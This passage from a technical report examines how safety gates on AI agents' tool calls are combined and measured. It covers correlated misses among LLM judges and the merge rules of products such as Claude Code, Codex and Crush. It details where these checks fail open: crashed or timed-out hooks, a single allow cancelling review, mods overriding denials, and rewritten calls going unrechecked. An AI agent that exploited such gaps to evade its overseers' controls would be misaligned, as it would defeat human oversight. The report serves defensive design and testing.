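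Chaining does work for simpler rules. If a rule forbids something outright, so that no later event can repair a violation, its monitor can safely run before any other. Two such monitors therefore give the same result in either order. Most of the purchasing rules are of this kind, such as "never buy from an unverified supplier". But the proofs do not cover monitors that change values, so they cannot settle the problem of the corrected price.

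Another approach includes replacement actions in the merge itself. Carter (2012), in *A Principled Approach to Policy Composition for Runtime Enforcement Mechanisms*, describes rules for combining policies that can return an alternative action as well as a grant or a denial. A designer can define such rules with truth tables, which can record, for example, that a denial outweighs an alternative. But if one policy proposes 5 units and another proposes a different supplier, and the table picks one proposal, the other policy's verdict does not cover the chosen action, which still needs a recheck.

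### Charging a budget only after every gate agrees

A gate that leaves a purchase order unchanged can still cause problems through side effects. For example, the spending engine may deduct €8,000 for an order that the supplier engine then refuses. A memory-limit policy in *Types and Effects for Non-interfering Program Monitors* has the same weakness. It subtracts each request from the program's quota as soon as it accepts it, so the program would lose part of its quota if another policy then suppressed the request.

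The *Polymer* system avoids this by separating evaluation from commitment. Each policy has three functions:

1. *Query* returns a suggestion about the action and must have no side effects.
2. *Accept* runs when the system is about to follow that suggestion, and may update the policy's records.
3. *Result* receives the outcome after the action has run.

Under this design, the spending engine would deduct the €8,000 only after all engines have answered and the merged verdict is allow.

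Some records need to change after a refusal, such as a counter that suspends an agent after five denied orders. *Accept* can update them, because the system also calls it before following a suggestion to refuse. The counter should depend on the merged verdict, because if each engine updated it during evaluation, an engine that the sequence skipped would not count the refusal.

Bauer and colleagues also anticipated part of the recheck. In their system, a policy can suggest running other code before it decides, and the system then queries the policy again about the original action. The system also monitors any security-sensitive action that a policy performs, so a correction cannot bypass the other policies.

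### Two agents spending from one budget

When evaluation is separate from commitment, two agents' actions can be approved against the same state before either is committed. Suppose €10,000 remains and two agents each propose an order for €6,000 at the same moment. Each order is evaluated against the full €10,000, both pass every gate, and the company spends €12,000. Assumption A7 excludes this case from Besanson's guarantee. There are three common remedies, each with a drawback.

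The system can process one order at a time, from evaluation to payment. This prevents overspending, but an order that waits two days for a manager would block all the others.

Alternatively, the system can make tentative reservations, as described earlier, each in a single indivisible step. This protects the budget, but an order that is later denied can block one that would otherwise have gone through. If the first agent's order reserves €6,000, the second agent's order fails for lack of money. The supplier engine may then deny the first order, and the company buys nothing. Reservations also need an expiry date, or abandoned orders would hold money indefinitely.

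The third option is to evaluate an order without reserving money, then check the budget again and deduct in one indivisible step. The deduction succeeds only if the money is still there. If another order has used it, the system evaluates the late order again. This suits short checks and budgets that few agents share. With many agents, the system may have to evaluate the same order repeatedly because other orders keep using the money first.

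If an order carries several duties, such as deducting the money and notifying the budget holder, the system may also have to ensure that either all of them happen or none do. *PoCo*, a language for policies with obligations, includes such "atomic" obligations among its design goals. A notification is harder to undo than a deduction, so the system should send it last.

Gates that rewrite actions complicate these races. Suppose only €4,000 is left when the resource gate evaluates the late order, and the gate scales the order down to fit. Every gate then has to evaluate the new version, and a third agent may spend money in the meantime. The limit on rounds of correction therefore has to include the rounds that other agents cause.

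Database designers call a system *serialisable* if handling requests simultaneously always gives a result that handling them one at a time, in some order, could also have given. Serialisable deductions would prevent the €12,000 overspend. Besanson lists serialisation and coordination between several agents among the problems he leaves open.

Even a serialisable system gives the money to whichever agent asks first, and no rule for merging verdicts can change that. If the company cares which purchase goes ahead, it can collect the day's orders, rank them by urgency and evaluate them in that order. When an order arrived during the day then no longer matters, but urgent purchases have to wait until the evening.

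## Measurements: what stacked checks catch, miss and wrongly refuse

A merge can only keep the refusals that the engines make, so a harmful action that every engine allows still runs. How often this happens depends on how many harmful actions each engine misses and whether the engines tend to miss the same ones. Adding an engine to catch more harmful actions may also block more legitimate ones.

### When two gates miss the same action

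The usual argument for stacking gates is that their miss rates multiply. If each of two gates misses 10% of harmful actions, the two together should miss only 1%. This holds if their misses are independent, meaning that a harmful action the first gate misses is no more likely than any other harmful action to get past the second.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested stacked gates on 1,119 labelled agent actions from three collections. Of these, 560 should be blocked and 379 allowed. The other 180 deserve a warning, and Yang left them out of both error rates, for misses and for wrong refusals. One gate checks the proposed action against 174 text-pattern rules. The other four gates, called judges, are language models that read the action and return a verdict. Three are from Anthropic and one is from OpenAI. Yang collected each gate's verdicts separately and counted a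 harmful action as missed only if every gate in the stack missed it, which is how a strictest-verdict merge works.

The rule gate missed 13.4% of the harmful actions, and two judges each missed 10.5%. The gate and the first judge both missed 1.3% of the actions (7 of 560), close to the roughly 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. The two judges both missed 5.2% (29 of 560), compared with the 1.1% expected from independent errors.

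Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln P / ln g

Here P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the gates' own miss rates. The formula gives n, the number of independent gates, each missing a share g of harmful actions, that would produce the observed P. For the rule gate and the judge, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) ≈ 0.119 and n is about 2.1, so the pair missed about as many harmful actions as two independent gates would. For the two judges, n is about 1.3.

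Every pair of judges was worth 1.2 to 1.6 independent gates, while the rule gate paired with a judge was worth 1.8 to 2.1. All four judges together were worth at most 1.8. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. A fifth judge, from DeepSeek, evaluated two of the three collections and was worth 1.3 to 1.4 independent gates when paired with each of the others.

Judges can miss the same actions without sharing any specific flaw, because some actions are harder to recognise as harmful. Suppose each judge misses 1% of the easier half of harmful actions and 20% of the harder half, or 10.5% overall. Even if two judges' errors are independent within each half, both miss 0.01% of the easier actions and 4% of the harder ones. That is 2% overall, nearly twice the 1.1% that multiplying their overall miss rates predicts. Yang estimated that shared difficulty accounts for between 32% and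 62% of the judges' overlap, depending on how difficulty is measured and misses are counted, so the data do not settle the cause.

### What an extra gate adds

A gate's own miss rate turned out to be a poor guide to its value in a stack. Yang formed the four possible stacks of three judges and counted the harmful actions that each stack missed but an additional gate caught. Summed over the four stacks, the rule gate caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22. (These figures count an escalation as a miss. If it counts as a catch, they are 31 and 21.)

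Yang then added rules for cloud systems to the rule gate. This lowered the gate's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the number of catches it added to those of the judges stayed at 86, because no stack of three judges had missed any of the newly caught actions. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions by itself but caught nine that the judges had missed. A company choosing its next gate should therefore test it together with the gates it already has.

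The equivalent-layer figure has the opposite limitation, since it measures overlap and not accuracy. If two gates each miss half of all harmful actions and their misses are independent, the pair scores a perfect 2 but still lets a quarter of harmful actions through.

### Where the rule gate's advantage shrinks

The rule gate and all three collections come from Yang's AgentTrust project. The developers tuned the rules on one collection and added rules to fill gaps revealed by a second. On the third, which covers areas the default rules do not target, such as cloud identity and databases, the rule gate missed 46 of 87 harmful actions. On a collection of risky code from another team, it missed 431 of 558 cases, and three judges each missed between 336 and 407. On that collection, the rule gate and a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, although they still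 overlapped less than two judges did.

Yang does not claim that the rule gate and the judges are independent. Before collecting the final judges' verdicts, Yang set a standard for independence, under which the data had to rule out that a miss by one gate doubles or halves the odds of a miss by the other. None of the four pairs met it. The difference between the two kinds of pair is clear only when Yang pools the collections, because the uncertainty ranges mostly overlap within each collection. Nobody in the test adapted their actions to the gates, so the joint miss rate of 1.3% does not measure how often a determined attacker would get past both.

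The miss rate also depends on how escalations are counted. OpenAI's judge escalated 47 of the 560 harmful actions, so its miss rate is 1.4% if human reviewers stop all 47 and 9.8% if they stop none. Yang had no data on human reviewers and reports results both ways. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on the method, and in each case counting escalations as catches favoured the judge that escalated most.

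### Wrongful refusals add up

Under deny-overrides, a legitimate action fails if any engine wrongly refuses it. Suppose five engines each wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate actions, independently of one another. A legitimate action passes all five with probability 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.859, so the stack refuses about 14% of them. To keep the total at 3%, each engine could wrongly refuse only about 0.6%.

A wrongful refusal is more likely over a whole task than on a single action. If a task needs ten legitimate actions and all the mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing it without a wrongful refusal is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%.

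When engines tend to make the same mistakes, the stack misses more harmful actions but wrongly refuses fewer legitimate ones. If five engines each wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate actions, the stack refuses 3% when they all refuse the same ones and 15% when no two refuse the same one. In Yang's data, the rule gate and the DeepSeek judge each raised false alarms on 17 of 246 legitimate actions, and six of these were the same. Together they flagged 28 (11.4%), compared with about 33 if their false alarms had been independent. Yang treats this overlap as an observation about one judge, since the other judges shared at most one false alarm with the rule gate.

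A gate can also lower one error rate at the expense of the other. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions and raised false alarms on 4 of the 379 legitimate ones. When Yang reran the test with the older Sonnet 4.6, it missed only 21 but raised 76 false alarms. Counting only misses would make the older model look far better, even though it flagged a fifth of the legitimate actions. (The comparison does not isolate the model version, because Yang also delivered the tasks differently. In an earlier run recorded as Sonnet 4.6, the model missed 38 and raised 6 false alarms.)

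### Scoring a refusal and a permission together

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) test for both errors at once in *Deny Without Disabling*, using a method they call *authorisation-paired evaluation*. Each test case pairs a prohibited use of some information with an authorised use that the task requires. Suppose the purchasing agent holds two supplier records and has to send one to a freight company, while policy forbids sending the other. The system succeeds only if it sends the first record and withholds the second.

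Let D be 1 if the prohibited use happens and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the authorised use happens and 0 otherwise. The score for the pair is C = (1 − D)A. A gate that refuses everything has D = 0, which looks perfect in a test of prohibited uses alone, but it also has A = 0, so C = 0. A gate that allows everything has A = 1 but also D = 1, so C is again 0.

Zhang and colleagues score each pair of prohibited and authorised uses together before averaging. Separate averages for the two kinds of use can hide a complete failure. If a gate refuses everything in half of the scenarios and allows everything in the other half, it blocks 50% of prohibited uses and permits 50% of authorised ones, but never decides both uses in a pair correctly.

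Pairing also shows when a gate lacks the information it needs. If its only input is that both records contain supplier data, it has to treat them alike and will get one of them wrong. In the tests, reviewers that checked only the type of data usually withheld the prohibited value, but never got both halves of a pair right. Once the system identified each item and enforced the decision in software, it got about 99% of pairs right.

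Another experiment varied only what the gate could read, keeping the proposed actions and the policy fixed. The protected information was spread over messages from several agents. When the gate checked each message separately, 413 of 480 prohibited actions went ahead. When it checked the messages together, none did. In both cases, 459 of 480 authorised actions went through. The gate let an action proceed if it could not identify the protected item, so failing to identify the item had the same effect as abstaining and being overridden by another engine's allow. Refusing every action with an unidentified item would have stopped the prohibited actions, but also authorised ones.

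A comparison of two ways to assemble information, one using a language model and one using ordinary software, gives the clearest case for measuring both errors. Neither led to a prohibited action in 80 runs. But of the 40 runs where the action was authorised, the language model version completed only 14, while the software version completed all 40.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their controls on 24 pairs of runs adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. The targeted prohibited action happened in 21 of 24 runs without the controls and in none with them. Runs that met the benchmark's measure of useful work rose from 9 to 21, partly because that measure also penalises unwanted side effects. The agent made the exact legitimate call the task prescribed in only five runs with the controls and five without. All these runs used Sonnet 4.5. In an exploratory comparison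 with a Qwen model, the controls reduced useful work. The researchers constructed most of the other scenarios to study particular failures, so the results do not show how common those failures are in practice.

### Two systems that merge policies

Tripathi and colleagues tested a runtime based on their seven-part policy algebra, using a workload they built themselves. Its 612 action sequences contain 842 unsafe and 1,094 safe events, ranging from misused tools to exhausted budgets. They compared the runtime with a simpler system that checks the user's role and a list of permitted tools.

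| Measure | Roles and tool list | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe events with an intervention | 565 of 842 (67.1%) | 798 of 842 (94.8%) |
| Safe events with an intervention | 23 of 1,094 (2.1%) | 46 of 1,094 (4.2%) |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Median time per check | 38 ms | 71 ms |

An intervention is any decision other than letting an action run immediately and without restriction. The 798 interventions were 619 denials, 121 requests for approval and 58 redirections towards saving a usable result. Denials alone cover 73.5% of the unsafe events, which is also the figure the paper's illustrative evaluation script would produce, because it counts only denials. Whether the 121 requests for approval prevented harm depends on the people who answered them.

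Tripathi and colleagues trace the 44 unsafe events that ran to problems such as mislabelled documents and incomplete tool descriptions, which no way of combining policies can correct.

The trade-off between missing unsafe actions and refusing safe ones also depends on how common unsafe actions are. In this workload, where 43% of events were unsafe, the policy algebra stopped 233 more unsafe events than the simpler system and 23 more safe ones, a ratio of about ten to one. If a company's agents propose 10,000 actions of which only 100 are unsafe, then at the same rates the policy algebra would stop about 28 more unsafe actions and 208 more safe ones. That may still be worthwhile if the unsafe actions are serious, but the ratio is much less favourable than in the test.

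*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, evaluates its Most Restrictive Set algorithm by counting how many combinations of policies it rejects. The researchers wrote 16 policies for a catalogue of 32 tools and did not run agents on tasks. In its default mode, the algorithm rejected 95 of the 120 possible pairs (79.2%) and 535 of the 560 possible groups of three (95.5%). A looser mode, which lets tools cleared for different levels of sensitivity work together, rejected 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of groups of three.

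These rates don't measure errors, because nobody labelled which combinations were dangerous and which ones agents needed for their work. They also depend on the catalogue. In the default mode, 91 of the 95 rejected pairs failed because the two policies had different sensitivity levels, so a catalogue with most policies at one level would produce far fewer rejections. One policy, for sending email, was incompatible with all the others, which would be a serious problem for many office tasks. The paper offers only three worked scenarios for the part of the system that tracks data while an agent works.

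### The effect of order and of the merge rule

None of these tests isolates the effect of order. The Microsoft researchers counted each pair of tools in both directions, but their merge operations are commutative, so the results had to agree. The tests also don't compare different merge rules on the same verdicts. The policy algebra differs from the simpler system in both what it checks and how it combines the results. The two Most Restrictive Set modes come closest because they differ by a single check, but without labels the comparison shows only that the extra check rejects 44 more pairs.

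Yang recorded each gate's verdicts separately, so the published figures allow a rough comparison of merge rules. The table applies three of these rules to the rule gate and the DeepSeek judge, on the 431 harmful and 246 legitimate actions that both evaluated. It assumes that a false alarm stops a legitimate action and that an escalation stops a harmful one. The figure of nine joint misses is derived from the correlation Yang reports between the two gates.

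| Merge rule | Harmful actions that run | Legitimate actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest verdict, either order | 9 (2.1%) | 28 (11.4%) |
| First verdict decides, rule gate first | 67 (15.5%) | 17 (6.9%) |
| First verdict decides, judge first | 41 (9.5%) | 17 (6.9%) |
| Permit-overrides, either order | 99 (23.0%) | 6 (2.4%) |

If the first verdict decides, 67 harmful actions run with the gates in one order and 41 with them swapped. Choosing the strictest verdict instead reduces this to nine, but blocks 11 more legitimate actions. Permit-overrides lets through more harmful actions than either gate would alone.

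The same calculation would work for all five original gates, since Yang has released their verdicts. It could not measure what happens when gates rewrite actions or share a budget, because recorded verdicts stay the same in any order. Measuring those effects would require running the gates live in different orders on the same proposed actions.

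## Deployed systems: what their documentation says about order

Several products let different people attach checks to one agent's tool calls, so their makers had to choose a rule for combining the verdicts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses *hooks*, small programs that run at set points in the agent's work. A hook that runs before a tool call is a gate, because it can block the call. The user, the project, the employer and any plugin the user installs can each register hooks, and none of these sets replaces another. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Crush, Charm's open-source agent, have similar hooks. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, checks tool calls against Cedar policies instead.

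### Where every gate runs

As of November 2026, Claude Code runs all the hooks that match a tool call in parallel, waits for every one to finish, and applies the strictest verdict. Anthropic ranks the verdicts, from strictest to least strict, as deny, defer, ask and allow. "Ask" and "defer" both escalate the call. "Ask" puts it to the user. "Defer", which works only when Claude Code runs without an interactive session, ends the agent's turn but keeps the call so that the program that started the agent can collect an answer and resume. Because the strictest verdict applies, neither a hook's place in the settings nor its speed can change the decision.

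Running every hook also preserves duties that running them in sequence would skip. In Anthropic's example, one hook logs each shell command and another denies forced recursive deletions. The log includes the denied deletion because the logging hook still runs. Unwanted side effects happen too, and Anthropic warns hook authors not to rely on one hook's denial to prevent another hook's side effects.

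Claude Code has a second layer of checks, called permission rules, which allow, ask about or deny particular tools and commands. In November 2026, Anthropic described a fixed order for them: deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, with the first match deciding. Because the rules are sorted by verdict, the first match is always the strictest. Unlike under first-applicable, the order in which the rules were written doesn't affect the result, and neither does how specific they are. For example, a rule that denies every `aws` command blocks even those that a narrower rule allows.

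The same principle applies to a shell command that joins several others. Claude Code runs it without a prompt only if every part qualifies, and a deny or ask rule applies if any part matches. Codex's rules for shell commands match a command's opening words and return allow, prompt or forbidden, and if several rules match, the strictest applies.

AgentCore policies can only allow or deny a call. In April 2026, AWS described AgentCore as following Cedar's usual rule, in which forbid overrides permit and the default is deny. An exception to a forbid policy has to go in an "unless" clause inside that policy. The clause lifts the prohibition but grants nothing, so the call still needs a permit from another policy. The policies cannot return "ask", so a system that requires a manager to approve large orders has to handle that approval outside them.

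Linux's *seccomp* feature has combined checks by strictness for many years. A program can install filters that restrict what it and its child processes can request from the operating system. The kernel runs all the filters on each request, even if an early one has already returned a result that would kill the process, and applies the strictest result. The order of the filters matters only when there is a tie. If two filters refuse a request with different error codes, the program receives the code from the filter installed last. The request fails either way, but the program may react differently to different codes.

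### Who can override a deny

Anthropic states that a hook's deny holds in every permission mode, including the one that skips permission prompts. As of November 2026, *mods* are an exception. These are plugins whose functions run inside Claude Code. A mod can approve a call that a hook has blocked if the computer has no managed settings (settings that an administrator imposes) and the user has not logged in through a Team or Enterprise plan. In the mode where the agent only plans its work, a mod can do this only for read-only calls.

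Whether Claude Code preserves a refusal depends on who manages the installation. On a personal computer, the same person usually chose both the hook and the mod, and the exception lets them override their own rule. A company that relies on hooks should check that every machine has managed settings, especially because a session that uses an API key does not count as an Enterprise login.

### When an allow cancels a review

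If one engine allows an action and another escalates it, several results are compatible with order independence and refusal preservation. Claude Code returns "ask", the stricter verdict. Crush and Codex's approval hooks in effect allow the action.

According to Crush's *Hooks*, as it stood in May 2026, a hook can allow a call, deny it or return no opinion. Deny outranks allow, and allow outranks no opinion. If every hook returns no opinion, the user gets the normal permission prompt, but a single allow skips the prompt if no hook denies the call.

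Crush has no verdict for escalation. Once the company has verified its supplier, a spending hook meant to send the €8,000 order to a manager can only deny the order or return no verdict. If it returns no verdict, the access hook's allow applies, so the normal prompt does not appear and nobody sees the order.

OpenAI's *Hooks* described the same rule for Codex in May 2026. One type of hook runs when Codex is about to ask the user for approval. If any of these hooks denies the request, it is blocked. Otherwise, a single allow lets it proceed without the prompt, and if no hook decides, Codex asks the user. This is useful for routine requests, but one permissive hook can also approve requests that the other hooks would have left to the user.

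Claude Code distinguishes an explicit request for review from a default prompt. When a hook returns "allow", Claude Code skips most prompts that would have appeared only because nobody had approved the call. The "allow" does not cancel another hook's "ask", and Anthropic specifies that deny rules and ask rules still apply. This resembles the remedy in the two-libraries example, where the default applied only after the merge.

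For this to work, hook authors have to distinguish between returning "allow" and returning nothing. In Claude Code, a hook that finishes successfully without output has made no decision, and Anthropic's *Hooks reference* (November 2026) notes that this does not approve the call. Crush's documentation likewise tells authors to leave out the verdict if their hook only rewrites a command. Yet one of its examples, a script that removes secrets from shell commands, returns "allow" together with the rewritten command. If the script were used unchanged on all shell commands, none of them would produce a permission prompt, and only a deny from another hook could stop one. A script that only cleans up a command should abstain, though the example may be meant to show all the fields at once.

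In Codex, a hook cannot rewrite a call without also allowing it. It must return "allow" with the new input, and Codex treats other combinations as errors.

### The same script in another product

People are likely to reuse hook scripts across these products. Crush is advertised as broadly compatible with Claude Code's hooks, and Codex sets environment variables under Claude's names so that existing plugin hooks can find their files. But the same answer from a hook can have different effects in different products.

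Suppose a company writes a hook for Claude Code that returns "ask" for any purchase above €5,000. Claude Code shows the user a prompt. In May 2026, Codex did not yet support "ask" from hooks that run before a tool call. According to OpenAI, Codex marked the hook as failed, reported an error and continued with the call. Codex's own approval settings might still have stopped the purchase, but the hook's "ask" would have had no effect. If the hook had returned "deny", it would have blocked the purchase in both products.

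Claude Code and Crush also handle rewrites differently. A Claude Code hook that changes a call must return the complete new input, because its output replaces the original input, whereas a Crush hook returns only the fields it changes. If someone reuses a Crush script in Claude Code without adapting it, a hook that corrects the unit price could replace the entire order with just that price.

### A chain in which an allow is final

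Chainlink, which builds software for blockchains, has a compliance system that checks transactions such as token transfers, whoever or whatever proposes them. Policies run one after another, and each returns one of three outcomes. "Reject" cancels the transaction, "Allow" approves it immediately, and "Continue" passes it to the next policy. According to Chainlink's *Policy Ordering and Composition* (as of May 2026), both Reject and Allow stop the sequence, so an early Allow skips every later policy.

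The page illustrates this with three policies on transfers: one that checks the sender's identity credentials, one that caps transfer size, and one that lets administrators bypass checks. An administrator skips both the identity check and the cap if the bypass comes first, but has to pass both if it comes last. Chainlink recommends putting security checks first, business limits next and permissive overrides last, and warns that a single misplaced policy can create a gap in compliance.

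In this example, the recommended order runs the bypass only after a transfer has passed both checks, so the bypass has nothing left to skip. If every policy returns Continue, the system applies a default answer, which is allow unless somebody changes it. Under that default, every transfer that passes the two checks goes through, and the bypass makes no difference. If the default is reject, only the bypass can approve a transfer, so only administrators can make one.

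One line of the advice is to place an Allow policy after the checks it is meant to bypass. This cannot work under Chainlink's own rules, because a failed check ends the chain before the Allow policy runs. The advice presumably means that the bypass should come after the checks that apply to everybody. But Chainlink's *Policy Management*, as of April 2026, describes a bypass at the start of the chain as a common pattern. The two pages recommend different policies, so a company has to decide whether its administrators should be exempt from the cap before it can tell which position is wrong.

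Adding a policy later can also introduce mistakes. If the person adding it doesn't choose a position, the system puts it at the end. In a chain that follows the recommended order, that is after the administrators' bypass, so a new sanctions check would not apply to administrators. Chainlink tells users to review the whole chain after every change, which would catch this.

An early Allow also affects which transfers are counted. One of the available policies limits the total volume of transfers in a period and updates its counter only after approving a transfer. If the bypass runs first, the volume policy never runs, so the administrator's transfer does not count towards the total. A Reject undoes the whole transaction, including earlier changes to counters, so a transfer that a later policy refuses does not count towards the total either.

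Chainlink says that most policies return Continue when their check passes. A chain of only such policies can meet the four conditions for sequential gating. If it does, its order affects only the reason given for a refusal and the transaction fee, which increases with every policy that runs. A company could get this result by writing the administrators' exemption into the cap itself, like the exceptions inside a forbid policy.

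### When a gate fails or never runs

A Claude Code hook denies a call by exiting with code 2 or by printing a structured verdict. Any other nonzero exit code without a valid verdict usually counts as an error that does not block the call. Exit code 1 is the usual sign of failure on Unix systems, so a policy script that crashes will typically let the call continue to the permission rules. A mistyped file path has the same effect because the hook never starts. Anthropic tells users to watch for an error notice when they first set up a policy hook.

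Timeouts work in the same way. Claude Code cancels most hooks that run before a tool call if they don't return a verdict within ten minutes, and the call goes on without them. If another hook has returned `allow` in the meantime, that verdict can decide the call, as when the supplier register fails to respond. Since version 2.1.295, users can prevent this by setting `onFailure` to `"block"` on hooks that run a command or contact a web address.

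On Windows, the default also depends on whether the computer has Git Bash, a program that runs Unix-style commands. If `onFailure` is not set, a failed command hook can block the call when Git Bash is missing, but lets the call continue once Git for Windows is installed. A company with both setups should set `onFailure` explicitly, because the same settings file can otherwise fail closed on one computer and open on another.

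Crush also lets a call proceed when a hook times out (after 30 seconds by default) and after most other hook errors. In May 2026, its documentation listed no setting to reverse this. A hook author could have the script catch errors and return a deny, but the script cannot do that once Crush has stopped it for taking too long. To deny a call before that happens, the script would need its own shorter time limit.

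Some tool calls never reach the hooks. In May 2026, Crush ran hooks for the main agent's tool calls but not for those of its sub-agents, although a hook could stop the main agent from starting sub-agents. Claude Code runs hooks for both the main agent and its sub-agents. OpenAI called Codex's hooks a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary because they covered only some kinds of tool call.

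### Two gates rewrite the same call

Hooks that run in parallel all receive the agent's original call. If two of them rewrite it, the product has to choose a result, which may be a call that no hook has checked.

As of November 2026, when more than one hook rewrites the same tool's input, Claude Code does not merge the rewrites or guarantee which one the tool will use. Users therefore cannot control the result by ordering the hooks, and the same settings might produce different results on different runs. Anthropic advises users to avoid having more than one hook rewrite the same tool's input.

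After a hook rewrites a call, Claude Code evaluates its permission rules against the new input, so a deny rule still applies to the corrected call. But these rules match text and cannot compare numbers, so the €5,000 limit has to be in a hook. That hook may have checked the order before another hook corrected its price, as in Besanson's simulation.

Claude Code comes closer to a full recheck in *auto mode*, in which a classifier reviews calls in place of the user. When a hook changes a call without returning a verdict, Claude Code can deny the changed version because the review covered the original. The agent can then submit the changed version for the classifier to review. The hooks run again and may still deny or escalate the call, but Claude Code discards any further rewrite, so the call that runs is the one the classifier reviewed. This limit also prevents two gates from reversing each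 other's changes forever. However, Anthropic lists exceptions. In many sessions, hooks that run a command can change shell commands and file edits without triggering the second review.

Crush runs its hooks in parallel but combines their changes in the order the configuration file lists them. If one hook changes the quantity of a purchase and another changes the supplier, the purchase gets both changes in either order. If both change the quantity, Crush keeps the value from the hook listed later. The result is repeatable but depends on order. Crush does not run the hooks again on the combined call, so one hook may have approved 400 units from one company while another hook replaced that company with a different one. If a hook denies the call, Crush discards all the changes.

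Crush's guide summarises its rules as first deny wins and last rewrite wins. Any deny blocks the call, so which one comes first doesn't affect whether the call runs. Crush collects the reasons from all the hooks, so only the order of those reasons in the message depends on the configuration.

Kubernetes, which manages software across groups of computers, handles requests to create or change objects in two phases. It runs *mutating* gates first, which may rewrite the request, and then *validating* gates, which may only accept or reject it. Outside services that rewrite requests run one at a time, and each receives the previous one's changes. When a later service changes the object, Kubernetes can call an earlier one again if its owner has enabled this, but it is not guaranteed to repeat the process until nothing changes. An owner who needs to enforce a rule on the final object should therefore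 use a validating gate. A gate that must both rewrite requests and validate them can be registered in both phases.

The order of the rewriters can still affect the object that reaches the validating gates, but every gate checks the same version, and any rejection stops the request. An agent product could adopt the same two phases by letting hooks rewrite a call first and then running every policy hook on the result. Linux made a similar correction to seccomp in version 4.8, and the kernel now runs the filters again after a tracing program, such as a debugger, has had the chance to change a system call.

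### The rules side by side

| System and date | Do all gates run? | Which verdict wins? | Can an allow end the checks early? | What does silence mean? | Two rewrites of one field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code hooks, November 2026 | yes | deny, then defer, ask, allow | no | permission rules and normal prompt | no guaranteed winner |
| Codex approval hooks, May 2026 | yes | deny, then allow | no | normal approval prompt | rewriting not available |
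| Crush hooks, May 2026 | yes | deny, then allow | no | normal permission prompt | the later hook wins |
| AgentCore, April 2026 | yes | forbid, then permit | no | deny | no rewriting |
| Chainlink, April and May 2026 | no | first Reject or Allow | yes | next policy, then a configurable default | no rewriting |
| Linux seccomp | yes | strictest | no | every filter must answer | filters cannot rewrite |
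| Kubernetes admission | until one rejects | any rejection | no | every gate called must answer | later rewriter edits the earlier result |

"Yes" in the second column refers to the gates that match a call and start properly. For Claude Code, the third column also leaves out the exception for mods.

### When the product does something else

Products can behave differently from their documentation. In *Support authoritative `allow`, `deny`, and `ask` verdicts from hooks*, ragnoroct, a user of the AI code editor Cursor, complained that hooks could return allow, deny or ask but that only deny had a meaningful effect. The company confirmed this in a reply, saying that a couple of users had reported the problem and that a bug ticket was open. As of July 2026, a Cursor hook that escalated an order would therefore not have produced a prompt by itself.

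According to another message in the thread, Cursor treats an empty answer as an allow, where most other products would fall back on the user's settings. The company had not confirmed this. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the reply, because if an allow has no effect, treating an empty answer as one should change nothing. The behaviour may have differed between versions or settings, and only a test could settle it. Nobody in the thread describes a harmful action that ran as a result, and the complaint is about lost verdicts, not the order of the hooks.

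The makers' warnings also do not show how often ordering mistakes happen. Chainlink's warning about misplaced policies shows that its designers foresaw the problem, but estimating its frequency would require a survey of real chains or a record of incidents.

A company can test its own installation without risk. To check that a failed hook blocks a call, Anthropic suggests registering a hook whose script does not exist, setting `onFailure` to "block" and asking the agent to list the files in a folder, which should fail. To test the merge rule with the same harmless command, the tester registers one hook that always allows it and another that always denies it, runs the command, swaps the hooks' order and runs it again. Replacing the denying hook with one that escalates, then one that returns no decision, then one that never returns would cover most of the table's columns in a few minutes. The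 tests are worth repeating after each update because several of the settings described here work only in recent versions.
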